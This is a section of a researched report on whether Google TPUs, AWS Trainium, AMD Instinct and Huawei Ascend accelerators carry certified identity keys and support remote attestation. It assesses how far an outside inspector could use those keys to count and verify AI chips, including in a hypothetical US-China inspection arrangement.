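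### What Google's Titan chip attests

Titan is a security microcontroller that Google first designed in 2014 and now puts on servers, network equipment and other data-center hardware. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes how each one gets its identity, in an automated room with no people inside. The new chip generates a random secret, burns it into its own fuses and derives a key pair from it. Another Titan, called the Scribe, collects the public key and signs a record of it, which goes into a Google database. The Scribe never receives the secret. This is slightly better than the arrangement for Nvidia's Hopper, where outsiders have to trust that Nvidia destroyed its copies of each private key.

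When a server powers on, Titan holds the CPU in reset. It checks its own firmware, then reads every byte of the CPU's startup firmware and verifies its signature. Titan lets the CPU run only after these checks. The startup firmware can then measure the software that loads next and send those measurements to Titan.

Google mainly uses the measurements to control access to its own network. Every server needs a private key and a certificate to communicate with other servers. Titan keeps this credential encrypted and releases it only if the server has started the approved software, so a server that can use its credential must have booted correctly. Google Cloud calls this "implicit attestation". It works well inside Google's network, but it doesn't produce a report that an outsider could check.

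A Titan that protects a CPU identifies the server, not the TPUs plugged into it. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* explains that trusted peripherals attest their hardware identity to Google's control plane, the software that manages the fleet, which doesn't admit a server whose hardware differs from the plan. If TPUs are among the trusted peripherals, Google would catch the swap in the example, but the document doesn't list them.

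Google can also pair a Titan directly with a machine-learning accelerator. The Titan then measures the accelerator's startup firmware instead of the CPU's. This resembles the A100 cards with a security chip on the board and has the same weakness, since someone with physical access can reach the wires between the two chips. Google's threat model includes attackers who tamper with the connection between a CPU and its Titan, and Google warns that they can bypass a separate security chip this way.

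### Whether the TPU has a key of its own

Google's remedy is Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust built into the chip it protects. Caliptra measures the chip's code and settings and signs the result with a unique, hardware-protected key. Evidence of this kind would put a TPU in the same class as a Blackwell, at least technically.

According to a Google Cloud document presented as current in September 2024, Caliptra helps protect firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". The document doesn't name any TPU generation, and the phrase may only list the kinds of chip that Caliptra suits.

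In the later *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google writes that it extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. Titanium includes both Titan and Caliptra, so Google may have built a root of trust into Trillium or only placed a separate Titan chip beside it. The document labels the TPU platform "Titan" in a diagram, describes the attestation keys as bound to Titan, and doesn't mention Caliptra. This evidence favors a separate chip, although Trillium could also contain a key.

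The best evidence of a key inside a TPU concerns a system that customers can't yet use. On 9 November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, designed for confidential computing. Its host has an AMD CPU whose memory protection works with the TPU. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD says the host checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) adds that AMD credits security features in the TPU as well.

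A host that gives a device access to protected memory must be able to tell that device from an impostor, so the 8tx very probably has a certified key. The companies haven't published the details, so the key could be in a separate chip on the same board, but AMD's mention of features in the TPU suggests it's in the TPU's own silicon.

Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* shows in a comparison of the systems that the 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, Google's new training chip. The 8t has a different host, which uses Google's Arm-based Axion CPU. If the 8tx has its key in the silicon, then every 8t has one too, whether or not Google ever lets customers use it. The same argument doesn't extend to earlier generations, because they use different silicon.

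| TPU generation | Security chip beside the TPU | Identity key inside the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Before Trillium | Titan in the host; beside the TPU, not documented | Not documented |
| Trillium (v6e) and Ironwood (v7) | Very probably, at least in Private AI Compute | Not documented, but possible |
| TPU 8t and 8tx | Not documented | Probable |
| TPU 8i and 8i Max | Not documented | Not documented |

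The lack of public documentation is weaker evidence that Google's TPUs have no attestation keys than it would be for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells attestation as a feature, so it has a reason to advertise it on every chip that supports it. Google owned all its TPUs until recently, so it could have used keys inside them for years without telling anyone.

Trillium and Ironwood matter most for the estimate. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists Trillium's peak performance as 4.7 times that of a v5e, which is a little under one H100e. The TPUs that Epoch AI counted in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100e each, so nearly all must have been Ironwoods or newer chips. That quarter and the one before added about 3 million H100e, roughly as much as all the TPUs in the table. Generations before Trillium therefore make up less than half of Google's TPU compute today, and probably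 much less. The eighth generation adds very little so far, because Google still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon" in mid-November.

### Private AI Compute

Google's most detailed claims about protected environments on TPUs concern Private AI Compute, a service announced in November 2025. It runs large Gemini models on data from people's phones and is supposed to keep that data hidden even from Google.

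For example, to have a recording summarized, a phone encrypts it and sends it to a front-end server, which runs in a trusted execution environment on an AMD CPU. That server passes the recording through other protected servers to a TPU, which runs the model and returns the summary. At each step inside Google, the two machines check each other's credentials before exchanging data. A machine gets its credential only after Google has compared its attestation with reference values.

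Google calls the TPU part of this chain a "hardened TPU platform" with privacy and security "comparable to a typical TEE", but not a trusted execution environment (TEE) itself. Nobody can log in to the platform to run commands, administrators have no access to the workload, and only attested software runs. Google also relies on the physical security of its data centers.

These protections, which may be very good, differ from those of a confidential virtual machine that a customer rents and checks. Google and AMD announced the 8tx as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, which implies that neither Trillium nor Ironwood offers it to cloud customers. TechRadar also found that, according to Google's documentation, TPUs can't currently be attached to its Confidential VMs. Trillium and Ironwood therefore don't support confidential computing if the definition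 requires that customers can use it.

The phone can't examine the TPU either. It checks that the front-end server can use a particular private key, and it relies on Google to let only approved servers use that key. Beyond the front-end server, the phone relies on each server having checked the next.

The security firm NCC Group, hired by Google, spent 100 person-days reviewing the design. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in their report on the review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found that a Google system called Borg Prime checks whether an attestation is valid. If it is, Borg Prime issues a signed token, and the other servers rely on the token instead of checking the attestation themselves.

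The reviewers judged that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google itself. Google could make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to altered servers. Because it designs and builds the TPUs, it could also add a hidden channel to them. The reviewers considered this risk unavoidable because known methods of running a model on encrypted data are far too slow.

Accepting this limitation was reasonable for a privacy service, where the main danger is an individual insider. The limitation is a bigger problem for an inspector who wants to know how many TPUs Google has, because Google, the party he doubts, issues the tokens.

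The review's coverage of the hardware was also limited. NCC Group spent 21 person-days reviewing the overall architecture, including the TPU platform, but its detailed work was on software, such as the encrypted connections and the front-end server. The review doesn't establish whether the TPU has its own key.

### Amazon's Nitro and Trainium

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs its rented machines on the Nitro System, which combines custom chips with a small hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart. AWS says that, by design, its staff cannot access these machines or the data customers send to accelerators.

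For years customers could set up an instance so that even their own administrators couldn't get in, but they had little way to verify that a running instance had that setup. In September 2025, AWS introduced EC2 instance attestation, which lets them check (AWS, 2025). *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk at the company's conference, reports that it also works for instances with GPUs and AI accelerators, which presumably include Trainium.

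Suppose Cedar, the customer from the earlier examples, wants to load a secret model onto a Trainium instance. Cedar first builds a machine image containing the operating system, the driver and its own software, and records a measurement of everything in it. When the instance starts, NitroTPM measures what loads. NitroTPM is the part of the Nitro System that acts as a trusted platform module. Cedar's software then requests a signed document containing those measurements.

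Cedar sends the document to AWS's key management service, which checks that it came from a genuine source and that the measurements match Cedar's policy. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the model's key with a public key from the document before releasing it, so only that instance can read it. Customers who don't want AWS to check the document can write their own verifier, and AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* is a guide for those who use another company's key service.

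The NitroTPM attestation document proves that the instance runs trusted software and drivers and started up properly. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025) also describes it as a way to verify the instance's identity. The document corresponds to the report from server 20 in the example of the moved accelerators. If Amazon replaced the Trainium chips in a server, the measurements of Cedar's image would stay the same. Cedar's driver would probably detect a different model of chip, but it might not detect a replacement of the same model.

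This matters little to Cedar, which already relies on AWS to provide the accelerator it pays for. It matters to someone counting accelerators.

None of this shows whether a Trainium chip has its own key. AWS could use such a key to check chips inside its data centers, and a customer's document might look the same with or without one. Amazon's chips are therefore best left unclassified on this point rather than counted as lacking a key.

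Instance attestation is a feature of the Nitro System, so its introduction doesn't show that Trainium2 or Trainium3 added security hardware that the first Trainium lacked.

Encrypted links between chips would be a clue that the chips can prove their identity in hardware. In 2024 AWS set out three principles for secure AI infrastructure, one of which requires encryption on all externally accessible links between accelerators, according to AWSInsider (2024). Chips need keys to encrypt a link, but the host could load temporary keys into them at startup, and those keys wouldn't prove a chip's identity to anyone else. So even if Trainium2 or Trainium3 encrypts its links, that wouldn't be enough to classify it.

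### Who can check today

Google can check its own fleet. Its database holds the public key of every genuine Titan, and its control plane rejects servers that fail their checks. To do the same, an outsider would need access to that database or a certificate that Google has agreed to honor. Google's factory procedure should make the keys fairly easy to audit, because the Scribes sign a record for each chip and Google registers every Scribe in person. But the audit would count only Titans, so an auditor would need another way to connect them to TPUs.

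Cloud customers are better off at Amazon, where they can verify the host's software themselves, than at Google, where they can't attach a TPU to a Confidential VM.

An outside auditor can verify less at either company. As of November 2025, Google planned to let experts inspect attestation evidence from Private AI Compute in a future release, so they could confirm that its servers ran only software approved for the service and open to outside examination. That would be an improvement for the service's users, but it would cover only the TPUs that Google assigns to Private AI Compute.

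Outside reviews of Amazon's system cover matters other than hardware identity. An AWS timeline (2026) lists an NCC Group review of the Nitro System in 2023, two years before instance attestation existed. It also lists a new Nitro component in 2026, with mathematical proofs that virtual machines stay isolated from each other. This isolation protects Cedar from AWS's other customers, but it doesn't identify a Trainium chip.

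AWS also supplies nearly every part of the system. It describes Trainium machines that use its own Graviton CPU as the host and Nitro for security, so an inspector who doubts Amazon has no other company's signature to check.

An inspector would be in a better position inspecting one of Amazon's customers than Amazon itself. Anthropic, for example, rents large numbers of Trainium2 chips. If Anthropic gave an inspector signed documents from its instances, AWS would be vouching for someone else's use of its machines, so it would have less reason to lie. The documents could help show what software Anthropic ran on those instances. They couldn't show that Anthropic had disclosed all its instances, so the inspector would also want AWS's billing records.

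### TPUs in other companies' data centers

Google is moving toward a similar position with the TPUs it places outside its own data centers. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that customers can now install TPUs in their own data centers, and that the TPU business has nearly 100 customers in all. Most may still rent TPUs in Google's cloud. According to TechRadar, Oracle also plans to offer TPUs on its cloud, and select customers will be able to install the 8tx at their own sites.

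This makes Google's certificates more useful, because Google would be vouching for chips that another company holds, as Nvidia does, rather than for its own.

But Google would need to give outsiders a way to check the hardware's identity. Nvidia publishes a verifier and runs a service that checks reports from anyone's GPUs. Google built its system for machines on its own network, where its control plane can refuse to give work to a suspicious server. It may not be able to do that in someone else's data center. If the buyer supplies the host servers, they might not have a Titan chip either.

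Physical access also becomes a bigger problem when TPUs are in a customer's data center. Inside Google, someone who wanted to tamper with the wires between a Titan and a TPU would have to get past guards and colleagues, but a buyer can do it in its own building with no time limit. A key inside the TPU would therefore add much more security in a customer's data center than in Google's.

The 8tx suits these conditions better than earlier TPUs do, because an AMD CPU in its host checks the accelerator's identity. A verifier would have evidence from two companies, although Google would presumably still certify the TPU. Ironwoods are more worrying because Google hasn't documented a way for an outsider to attest them. An Ironwood in a customer's building could therefore be harder to verify than one that Google kept.

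## AMD's Instinct chips

Like Nvidia, AMD sells its GPUs to other companies, so it could vouch for its Instinct chips as an outside party. But it has published much less than Nvidia about whether its chips can prove their identity. AMD claims an identity feature for the MI350 series, from 2025, and a fuller set of protections for the MI400 series, launched in July 2026. Little information is available for the older MI250X, MI300X and MI325X.

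AMD's security claims refer to two industry standards, SPDM and TDISP, which prove different things.

### What SPDM proves

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is a standard set of messages that a computer uses to question the devices attached to it. Nvidia's driver uses it to talk to a Hopper. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) describe three jobs for the protocol:

- **Identity.** The device signs the computer's challenge with its certified private key.
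- **Measurements.** The device returns signed fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
- **A secure channel.** The two sides agree on keys and encrypt their later messages.

As with a Blackwell's reports, Birch, the cloud company from the earlier examples, can block these messages but can't forge an answer.

SPDM doesn't require a confidential virtual machine. The slides include a case where an ordinary operating system checks its own devices, which is roughly what a Blackwell allows. This would be the most useful feature for an inventory of AMD chips.

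However, an SPDM response doesn't prove that the key is inside the GPU, because a manufacturer can put it in a separate security chip on the card.

### What TDISP adds

TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a confidential virtual machine bring a device inside its protected area. Without it, data for the GPU has to go through a shared buffer under a separate encryption scheme, as on Hopper.

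AMD (2023) explains in a white paper how its CPUs are meant to use TDISP. Suppose Birch rents a server to Cedar, the customer from the earlier examples:

1. A security processor inside the CPU opens an encrypted SPDM session with the GPU. The two agree on keys for encrypting the PCIe link, the connection between them.
2. Birch asks the security processor to assign the GPU to Cedar's virtual machine. The GPU enters a "Locked" state, in which it does no work and its security settings can't change without causing an error.
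3. Cedar's virtual machine examines the GPU's certificates and its signed measurements. It also reads a report on how Birch has connected the GPU to the machine's memory, which would reveal, for example, that Birch had substituted a different device for part of the connection.
4. If Cedar's software is satisfied, the GPU enters the "Run" state and can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.
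5. When Cedar finishes, the GPU must erase Cedar's data before it returns to the "Unlocked" state.

SPDM shows which device answered and what firmware it was running. TDISP shows that the same device, with its settings frozen, is the one Cedar is using. Link encryption stops anything between the CPU and the GPU from reading the traffic or impersonating either one.

TDISP is built on SPDM, so a GPU that supports TDISP must have an identity key and a certificate. But a GPU can answer SPDM challenges without supporting TDISP.

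TDISP would also make cheating harder. Birch can easily forward one short challenge to a GPU in another country, but it would struggle to forward all the traffic between a CPU and a working GPU. As with Hopper, the drawback is that the GPU has to be attached to a confidential virtual machine on a suitable CPU.

AMD helped write TDISP, which the standards body PCI-SIG published in 2022. According to AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026), its EPYC 9005 server CPUs can use TDISP to extend their protection to devices, if the device and the rest of the machine support it. AMD's GPUs lagged behind its CPUs in supporting TDISP.

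### The MI350 series

In its MI355X data sheet, AMD claims that the whole MI350 series has secure boot, secure updates and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which it says verifies that a GPU is authentic.

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a standard way to derive keys from a secret in the hardware. In outline,

derived secret = F( device secret, H(first firmware) )

where H is a hash function and F mixes its two inputs so that nobody can work backward to the device secret. The device makes a key pair from the result, so the key changes if the firmware does, as with Hopper's attestation key.

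A DICE identity that AMD certifies would be enough to prove what a chip is, but AMD doesn't explain what it means by "platform-level". AMD sells the MI355X in groups of eight on a shared board, so the phrase might mean one identity for the whole board. In that case, Birch could swap the GPUs without changing the key.

A brochure for the MI350P (AMD, 2026) counts against that reading, because it uses the same phrase for a plug-in card with a single GPU. The key could still be in a separate chip on the card, as with some A100s. AMD's newest brochures use "device-level" instead, which suggests a change between the two generations, though possibly only in the wording.

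The MI350 series probably has an identity key for each GPU or card, but the only evidence is a sentence or two of marketing. The feature table in AMD's architecture paper for the series lists virtualization and protection against memory errors, but no security features.

How AMD's chips are classified matters more than the company's market share suggests. AMD had sold about a million H100e by September 2025. If it kept its share of sales, it sold about 1.6 million more in the following year, presumably mostly from the MI350 series. That would be nearly 4 percent of the world's AI compute, several times as much as all surviving A100s.

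Support for confidential computing on these chips is more doubtful. AMD's MI350P brochure says that customers can combine the card with an EPYC 9005 CPU for "Confidential AI", but the only technology it names is SEV, which protects a virtual machine's memory on the CPU. A month earlier, AMD wrote that the MI400 family uses TDISP to extend the trusted area to the GPU, which suggests that the MI350 does not do this.

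The MI350P claim therefore most likely means Cedar's data is safe while in the CPU's memory. Once the data reaches the GPU, no protection AMD has documented would keep Birch from reading it.

### The older chips

The MI250X, MI300X and MI325X probably check their own firmware at startup, as Nvidia's chips of the same age do. This check would not prove anything to an outsider. AMD's statement about the MI400 implies that these three earlier chips can't join a confidential virtual machine through TDISP, but it doesn't rule out that they have an identity key.

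These chips are best left unclassified, like Amazon's. An MI300X counts as about 1.3 H100e, which is also about the average for the AMD chips in the installed-base table, so the MI300X generation probably supplied most of AMD's compute in late 2025.

Nvidia switched on attestation in Hopper chips it had already sold, but there is no sign that AMD has done the same with Instinct. AMD might be able to do so for the MI350 series. If the keys and certificates are in place, it may need to release only firmware, a verifier and reference values. TDISP is harder to add later because it needs circuits that encrypt the link and isolate each customer's work, and an update can't supply those circuits if the MI350 lacks them.

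### What customers can use

The *Compatibility matrix* in AMD's driver documentation covers assigning a whole MI350P to a virtual machine running on VMware's software. This gives the virtual machine control of the GPU, but it doesn't make the machine confidential or give it a signed report.

The large cloud providers rent out confidential virtual machines that run on AMD's CPUs. AMD lists offerings from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but none that includes an Instinct GPU.

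| Chips | In the silicon | In released software | For cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X, MI300X, MI325X | Identity key not documented; probably no TDISP | GPU attestation not documented | CPU attestation at most |
| MI350X, MI355X, MI350P | Identity key probable, location unclear; probably no TDISP | GPU attestation claimed, but no public verifier found | CPU attestation at most |
| MI455X (Helios) | Identity key and TDISP, according to AMD | Attestation claimed, but no public verifier found | No confirmed offering |

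CPU attestation wouldn't reveal that Birch had moved the GPUs to another server, for the reasons given earlier.

### Certificates and reference values

For its CPUs, AMD runs the kind of service an inspector needs. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that anyone can request a certificate for a particular physical CPU running particular AMD firmware. AMD signs it through an intermediate certificate for the product family, which links it to AMD's root certificate. The inspector can get all of these from AMD instead of relying on copies from Birch. AMD first published the technical rules for the service in 2021, according to the revision history in its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025).

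That service covers CPUs, and AMD doesn't appear to offer an equivalent for Instinct GPUs. An outsider with a signed report from an MI355X would apparently have no public source for the root certificate, revocation status or reference values, all of which Nvidia provides for its own GPUs.

AMD also documents attestation for the MA35D, an accelerator card outside the Instinct line. *SPDM Attestation* covers the measurements that the card returns over SPDM and shows how to create a signed file of reference values to compare them with.

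Makers of independent tools seem to be waiting to add AMD support. For example, *cgpu attest*, a small open-source program for checking GPUs, supports Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips but lists AMD support as "planned".

AMD may privately give large customers the certificates and tools to check their own GPUs. An outside inspector would need AMD or the customer to share the same material.

TDISP doesn't specify who checks a device. AMD's white paper leaves this to the virtual machine, which can either keep a copy of the manufacturer's root certificate or ask a remote party to approve the device. An inspector could be that remote party if AMD supplied the reference data needed for the check.

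### Helios

AMD's Helios rack competes with Nvidia's NVL72. It combines 72 MI455X GPUs, part of the MI400 series, with 18 EPYC "Venice" CPUs. AMD (2026) promises in a brochure that the rack has "device-level DICE identity and attestation", runtime attestation, and encryption of memory and links.

On paper, this puts the MI455X in the same class as Nvidia's Rubin. Helios should also avoid the problem with Nvidia's Grace racks, because AMD's server CPUs have supported confidential virtual machines for several generations.

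"Runtime attestation" could be the most important item for an inspector. If it means that a working GPU can sign a report at any time, a Helios rack would be as practical to inspect as a Blackwell server. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* goes further, promising "continuous attestation at every layer". But AMD hasn't said publicly whether this works without a confidential virtual machine, a question that matters a great deal for Hopper.

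Owners can divide a Helios rack into isolated groups of 4 to 72 GPUs. Techzine reports that confidential computing lets customers trust the rack with critical work even when other organizations share it. AMD doesn't specify how many GPUs one confidential virtual machine can include. Nvidia described Blackwell features in white papers months before customers could use them, so the features in AMD's brochures may not be available yet either.

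AMD describes Helios as a reference design that other companies use to build and sell their own racks. AMD would presumably certify the GPUs and CPUs in every version, but the switches and management controllers may come from other companies. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for instance, plans to use its own switch, designed with Broadcom. An inspector checking a whole rack might therefore need certificates from several companies.

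It is unclear whether any Helios racks had reached customers by early December 2026. In July, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that Helios was in full production and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter and increase into 2027 (Fierce Network, *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, 2026). The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported the same plan. The Next Web's *AMD's Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026) gave a slower schedule, with engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027.

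Later reports don't resolve the conflict. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* still described HPE as "slated to ship" the racks, with a launch scheduled for 2026. AMD was also still adding to the range. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reported in November on the MI450X, a version with less memory. The MI430X, for scientific computing and government projects, isn't due until 2027.

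Both schedules could be partly right if AMD delivered a few racks in the autumn and ships large volumes next year. Either way, Helios can't yet supply much of the world's compute. An MI455X has a peak 8-bit speed of about 20,000 trillion operations per second, or 10 H100e, so a full rack comes to about 730 H100e. AMD would have to deliver roughly 550 racks to reach 1 percent of the installed base.

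## Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend accelerators supplied about 4 percent of the compute in the installed-base table, nearly all of it in China. Huawei claims that Ascends have a hardware root of trust and can attest remotely, but it doesn't say which models do. China also has a large stock of Nvidia chips, many of them smuggled. The keys in Nvidia's chips are much better documented than those in Huawei's.

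### What Huawei claims

In a white paper on computing security, Huawei (2025) describes a root of trust built into its Ascend NPUs (neural processing units, its name for AI accelerators). The root of trust supports secure boot and DICE, the key-derivation standard that AMD also uses. An Ascend can measure its own software and produce a report of its identity and security status for a remote party to check. Huawei also describes a trusted execution environment on the NPU that blocks the host machine from accessing the NPU's private memory and wipes that memory between customers.

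Huawei can also scramble a model's weights so that only one particular NPU can run them, which suggests that each chip holds its own secret. But an outside verifier can't use that secret unless Huawei has certified it, and the paper doesn't describe certificates for individual NPUs.

The paper also doesn't name any Ascend model, and it warns that a customer's purchase may not include every feature described. The 910B and 910C were Huawei's main data-center accelerators when it published the paper in September 2025. The paper's claims are in the present tense, so they probably cover at least one of those two chips. Newer models, such as the 950 series, are more likely to have all the features.

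Huawei adds that its boot and security firmware passed evaluation under Common Criteria, an international security scheme. A 2023 evaluation document from Huawei describes firmware for a security block inside a larger chip, with a unique device identity and remote attestation. Some of its components share names with those in the white paper, so Ascends may well use a related design. But the document covers chips in firewalls and routers. It also assumes that no unauthorized person can touch the device, so the evaluation provides little assurance against an owner who wants to deceive an inspector.

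### The prototype and the cloud service

The most detailed public design for attesting an Ascend is *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a research prototype. Researchers at Huawei's Zurich research center and ETH Zurich built it on an Ascend 910A, a predecessor of the 910B. A root key in the chip's fuses provides its identity, the manufacturer signs the keys, and the chip measures its firmware as it starts. The customer doesn't have to trust the host computer, which is an advantage over Nvidia's Hopper, which needs a protected CPU to attest.

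The researchers had to modify the 910A's firmware, so their results don't show that Ascends on sale can do the same. They also assumed the cloud provider would supply the infrastructure for managing keys, which may suit a customer who trusts the provider but not an inspector checking the provider.

Huawei's cloud customers can already attest a protected environment on the CPU. The environment produces a signed document, which Huawei's key service checks before decrypting a customer's data. As with Amazon's NitroTPM, the document doesn't identify the accelerator. A version that combines CPUs and NPUs is a future development, according to Huawei's white paper.

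Huawei has another technique, called CoDA, that gives a confidential virtual machine safe access to an accelerator with no security features. The CPU protects the connection, so the accelerator never has to authenticate itself. CoDA could protect data on older Ascends, but it wouldn't help anyone count them. The servers are easier to identify because Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs and server-management chips have a root key in their fuses, according to the company's *Hardware RoT*.

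The 910B and 910C therefore probably contain an identity key, but this is unconfirmed. Huawei doesn't appear to publish a verifier, a root certificate or reference values that an outsider could use to check the key.

Even less is known about Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese maker. No public documentation of an identity key or attestation service for its chips has turned up. In May 2026 two Chinese government evaluation centers published the country's first "secure and reliable" list of AI chips. Being listed helps products enter critical sectors. The list includes the Ascend 310 and 910 but leaves out Cambricon, according to Li's *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (2026). Li doesn't say what the evaluators tested, so the list is weak evidence about whether either company's chips have identity keys.

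### The chips in China

Chinese companies have been able to buy Nvidia chips legally for most of the past six years, but the permitted models kept changing. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800 for China in late 2022, and the United States banned them in October 2023. Nvidia followed with the H20 in February 2024, which the United States banned in April 2025 and allowed again that July. Epoch AI expected sales of the more powerful H200 in 2026.

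Other chips arrived illegally. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that a fake real-estate company was a front for shipping Nvidia GPUs to China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia still calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is reasonable on a global scale, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 4 percent of the world's installed base, but it is a much larger share of China's.

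Analysts put 2024 sales of the H20 at about a million, and the quarter to April 2025 added about 400,000. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so together they supply about 0.21 million H100e.

Estimating the number of A800s and H800s takes more guesswork. Epoch AI attributes about 20 percent of Nvidia's AI chip revenue to them while they were legal. If Nvidia's total over that period was $26 billion, the two models brought in about $5.2 billion. That would buy 173,000 H800s at $30,000 each, or 426,000 A800s at $12,200 each, which is 0.17 million or 0.13 million H100e. The split between the models hardly affects the total compute, but it does affect how much of it can attest, because the H800 has a fused key and the A800 probably doesn't.

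The table is a rough estimate for the end of 2025. It includes a guess that Chinese buyers acquired 300,000 A100s before the first ban.

| Chips in China | H100e (millions) | Share | Identity key in the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | 0.70 | 38% | Probable, but unconfirmed |
| Smuggled Nvidia | 0.66 | 35% | Yes, for Hopper and Blackwell |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.21 | 11% | Yes |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 0.15 | 8% | H800 only |
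| Nvidia A100, sold legally | 0.10 | 5% | Probably not |
| Cambricon | 0.04 | 2% | Not documented |
| Total | 1.9 | | |

The total was about a tenth of the world's compute at the time. It leaves out smaller Chinese makers, and the smuggled figure could be from 0.29 million to 1.6 million. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model smuggling in its separate estimates of who owns the world's chips, so they can't narrow that range.

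The table also counts chips by location, not by who controls them. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, but Chinese companies can rent GPUs abroad, so this doesn't prove that the chips were in China. The B300s in China Telecom's network are better evidence that Blackwell chips are in China.

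### How much of it could attest

About half of China's compute has a documented Nvidia identity key if all the smuggled chips are Hoppers or Blackwells and half the revenue from the A800 and H800 came from the H800. The share falls to about 39 percent with the low smuggling estimate and rises to about 68 percent with the high one. It is probably lower than the world's comparable share, which was 64 percent counting only Hopper and Blackwell. If every Ascend also has a certified key, China's share is close to 90 percent, so the estimate depends more on Huawei's undocumented hardware than on Nvidia's.

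A smuggled H100 can sign a report just as a legal one can, but its owner has a strong reason to prevent this, because Nvidia could match the chip's identity to its sales records and trace the original buyer. Excluding smuggled chips leaves only the H20 and H800, which supply about 16 percent of China's compute.

Both are also Hoppers, so Nvidia supports attestation on them only in its confidential-computing modes. Most of the chips in China that could attest in ordinary use are probably smuggled Blackwells, whose owners are the least likely to cooperate.

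The mix has changed since 2025, but it's hard to say by how much. An H200 counts as one H100e, so sales of 300,000 would add more compute than every H20 in the table. Growth in Huawei's output, by contrast, would lower the documented share. Licensed buyers can also be hard to check. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports on an investigation that found empty offices and ties to sanctioned military suppliers.

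### Whose certificates count

Suppose the United States and China agree to let each other check declared data centers. The owner of a Chinese site declares 10,000 Ascends, and Huawei gives the American inspector its root certificate and reference values. The owner then secretly moves 3,000 of them elsewhere. If Huawei has certified 3,000 extra keys and loaded them onto an ordinary server, the inspector still receives 10,000 valid answers, no matter how good the root of trust in the real Ascends is.

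A Chinese inspector in Texas would have the same problem with Nvidia. Nvidia has commercial reasons to issue only genuine certificates, but the Chinese government could reasonably worry that the US government would order the company to issue false ones, or to approve firmware with a hidden function.

The American inspector would depend less on the other side than the Chinese inspector would, though. Up to half of China's compute has keys certified by an American company, which the American inspector might accept. Epoch AI has no evidence of significant Ascend sales outside China, so the Chinese inspector would find few, if any, Ascends in American data centers and would have to rely on American certificates almost everywhere.

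Observers from both countries could watch future chips receive their keys, but no outsiders watched Huawei make the 1.3 million Ascends already sold. For those, an inspector could visit the data center, challenge each chip and record its public key. He would then no longer need Huawei's certificate, but he would still need some assurance that Huawei hadn't kept a copy of the private key, because anyone with a copy could answer for the chip after he left.

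### The inquiry into the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia received American permission to resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data and asked for supporting documents. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act, and to unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

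Nvidia denied the allegation. A spokesperson told AP that its chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

This is consistent with what is known about the H20's identity key, which doesn't let Nvidia remotely demand a report or switch the chip off. Beijing has some grounds for concern, because Nvidia writes the firmware and could add functions in an update, though owners can refuse updates. The regulator doesn't appear to have published evidence of a backdoor.

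Chinese cloud companies help customers attest Nvidia GPUs. Alibaba Cloud's *构建异构机密计算环境*, a guide to confidential machines in Beijing, explains how to attest the GPU. Alibaba Cloud lists 96 gigabytes of memory per GPU and links of 900 gigabytes a second, which match the H20. Baidu's *创建异构机密计算实例* tells customers in China to run Nvidia's own verifier in "REMOTE" mode, which sends signed proof of the GPU's identity to the American company's checking service.

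The summons evidently didn't stop Alibaba from promoting remote attestation on these machines, as it did in Alibaba Cloud's *Build an OpenClaw confidential AI agent on heterogeneous confidential computing instances* (2026), which it updated ten months later.

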